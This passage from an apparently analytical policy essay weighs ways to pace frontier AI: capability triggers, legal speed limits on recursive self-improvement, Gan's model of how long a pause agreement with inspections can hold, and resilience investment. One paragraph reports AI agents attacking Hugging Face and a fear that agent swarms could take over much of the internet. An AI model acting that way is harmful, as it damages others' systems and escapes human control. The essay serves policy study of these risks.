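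Proposals of this kind have become common. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AIs above a specified level of capability appear. The economic plan that accompanied Amodei's June essay ties its measures to a harm, unemployment, instead of to capability. It has measures for unemployment of about 5%, about 10%, and an unprecedented level, with expanded unemployment insurance as the priority at 10%. Using the plan doesn't require forecasting AI. Waiting for a measured harm is reasonable with unemployment, because benefits still help people who have already lost their jobs, but it would be reckless with a biological weapon.

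Capability triggers depend on measurements that are often poor, and they have to go off early enough for the response to work. If the response takes a year and capability doubles every 3.6 months, capability will grow about tenfold in the meantime, so the trigger has to be set at a tenth of the dangerous level. Allowing for a twofold measurement error lowers it to a twentieth. For a danger that begins at a time horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, the trigger would be 100 hours. The best model is already at about 40 hours, so at this pace a legislature would have less than five months to pass the rule before a model reached the trigger.

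Whoever runs a capability test can influence the result, for example by giving the model fewer attempts or worse tools. Training compute is easier to verify, so lawmakers keep using it, but the amount needed for a given capability falls every year.

### Slowing development

Slowing AI growth so that capability takes twice as long to double helps as much as halving the institutional lag. At METR's latest pace, capability would grow about 1,000-fold over a three-year lag. With the doubling time twice as long, it would grow about 32-fold.

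In September, Amodei (2026) endorsed this idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about how advanced AI might go wrong. Trying to solve the problem then was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models reveal far more, and he believes an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

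He gives two reasons for the change: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. He proposes putting outside evaluators inside every leading company, then coordinating among democracies, then seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments.

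In November, Amodei (2026) rejected a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but asked for legal speed limits on recursive self-improvement (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Anthropic has adopted a small limit of its own and will wait 14 days before using a new leading model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). In *AI*, Parekh (2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks.

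These delays are modest. Six weeks is about a third of METR's 131-day doubling time. If a company produces a new leading model every four months and its research stops completely during each wait, a 14-day wait would slow it by about a tenth, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by a third or a little more. The real effect would be smaller, since researchers can keep using the previous model. Investors don't seem to have seen the plan as a sacrifice. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, though other news may have contributed.

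Some supporters of pacing would still let AI progress speed up. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who signed an open letter calling for pacing. Ball says he and most of the signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's". Institutions that can't keep up now would then fall behind faster than they do today, though not as fast as they would without any limit.

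The hardest problem for any slowdown is a rival that doesn't join. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Li Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, models two competing countries and tests a rule much like Amodei's speed limit. The rule requires researchers to use the AI model from a fixed number of months earlier. In Gan's model, it lowers the chance of a catastrophe caused by the leading country from 75% to 68%. But if the other country keeps racing, the worldwide chance rises from 80% to 87%, because the rival catches up just as AI becomes most dangerous.

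That result assumes that the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other. If both countries run to completion, the same rule lowers the worldwide chance slightly, from 99% to 97%. Neither pair of numbers is a forecast, but the change of direction shows that the rule's effect depends heavily on what the winner can do.

### How long an agreement to pause could last

Gan mainly studies an agreement in which both countries stop improving AI but continue safety research. The leader starts six months ahead. If only the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because most of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader and there is less to copy as the gap closes. The leader therefore has a response window of 12 months to discover that the follower is cheating and resume development.

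Compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a secret project that starts later has more chips and catches up faster, even though the capability gap is the same. A project that starts one year into the pause needs 8.6 months to catch up, and one that starts two years in needs 5.7.

A shorter window calls for more inspection. Let m be the average number of times a month that inspectors would detect a secret project. Within a window of w months, they catch a cheat with probability 1 − e^(−m·w). Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 for cooperating, 1.0 for an open race and 3.2 for cheating undetected. For cheating not to pay,

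m ≥ ln((3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)) / w = 0.383/w

Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, and inspection costs it 27·m, so neither will accept an m above 1.5/27, or 0.056. Both conditions can hold only while the window is at least 6.9 months, which it is until month 18.9 of the pause. Other assumptions move the date:

| Assumption | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
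| Main example | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | Never |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

For comparison, the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* imagines a pause of five years between the United States and China.

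The mechanism is more convincing than the dates, because Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says that no evidence guides two of the values behind them. When he replaces the assumed risks with those of the scenario he started from, the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing is so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart the race, so the threat to restart it doesn't deter the follower. If the chance of catastrophe from full-speed development is 25% instead of 75%, cooperation is worth less and the agreement fails almost immediately.

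Even in the main example, inspectors catch only about 32% of secret projects in time. That is enough to leave cheaters worse off on average, but few governments would feel safe with it. The model also assumes that being overtaken during the pause is a decisive loss. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts and still finishes first, so the follower gains nothing decisive if the goal is to finish first.

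The response window shrinks because compute grows. Gan takes that growth as given, but a treaty could limit chips as well as research. If inspectors could count the chips reliably, the window would stop shrinking, though each country would have to trust that the other had no hidden data centers.

### Building resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be adopted slowly enough to leave time for adjustment, and they would rather make society resilient than control how capable AI becomes. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they recommend policies that help whether or not the more dramatic forecasts come true. They would put defences where attacks occur, such as in computer networks, instead of inside AI models. Regulators would deal with specific harms as evidence of them appears. They also argue that restricting advanced AI to a few companies can make society more fragile, because one failure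 would then affect everybody.

This approach works against dangerous models from any source, including foreign ones and those that people have already downloaded. It is also useful after a plateau, when the capabilities remain. And some of it needs no forecast at all. If an investment brings a benefit B even when AI never reaches the threshold, the break-even rule becomes

p·e·H + B > C

A system that detects new diseases early would help in a natural epidemic. If that benefit alone covers the cost, the investment is worthwhile even when p is zero.

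Regulating harms as they appear works only if society can survive the first one and learn from it. Software flaws mostly meet that condition, since a company can repair its systems after an attack. An engineered pandemic may not, and Amodei thinks attackers have a strong advantage over defenders in biology. Anthropic proposes resilience measures alongside its testing rules, and points out that disease surveillance, stockpiles and hardened infrastructure take years to build. A country that wants them in 2030 has to start paying for them before anyone knows whether AI will have levelled off by then.
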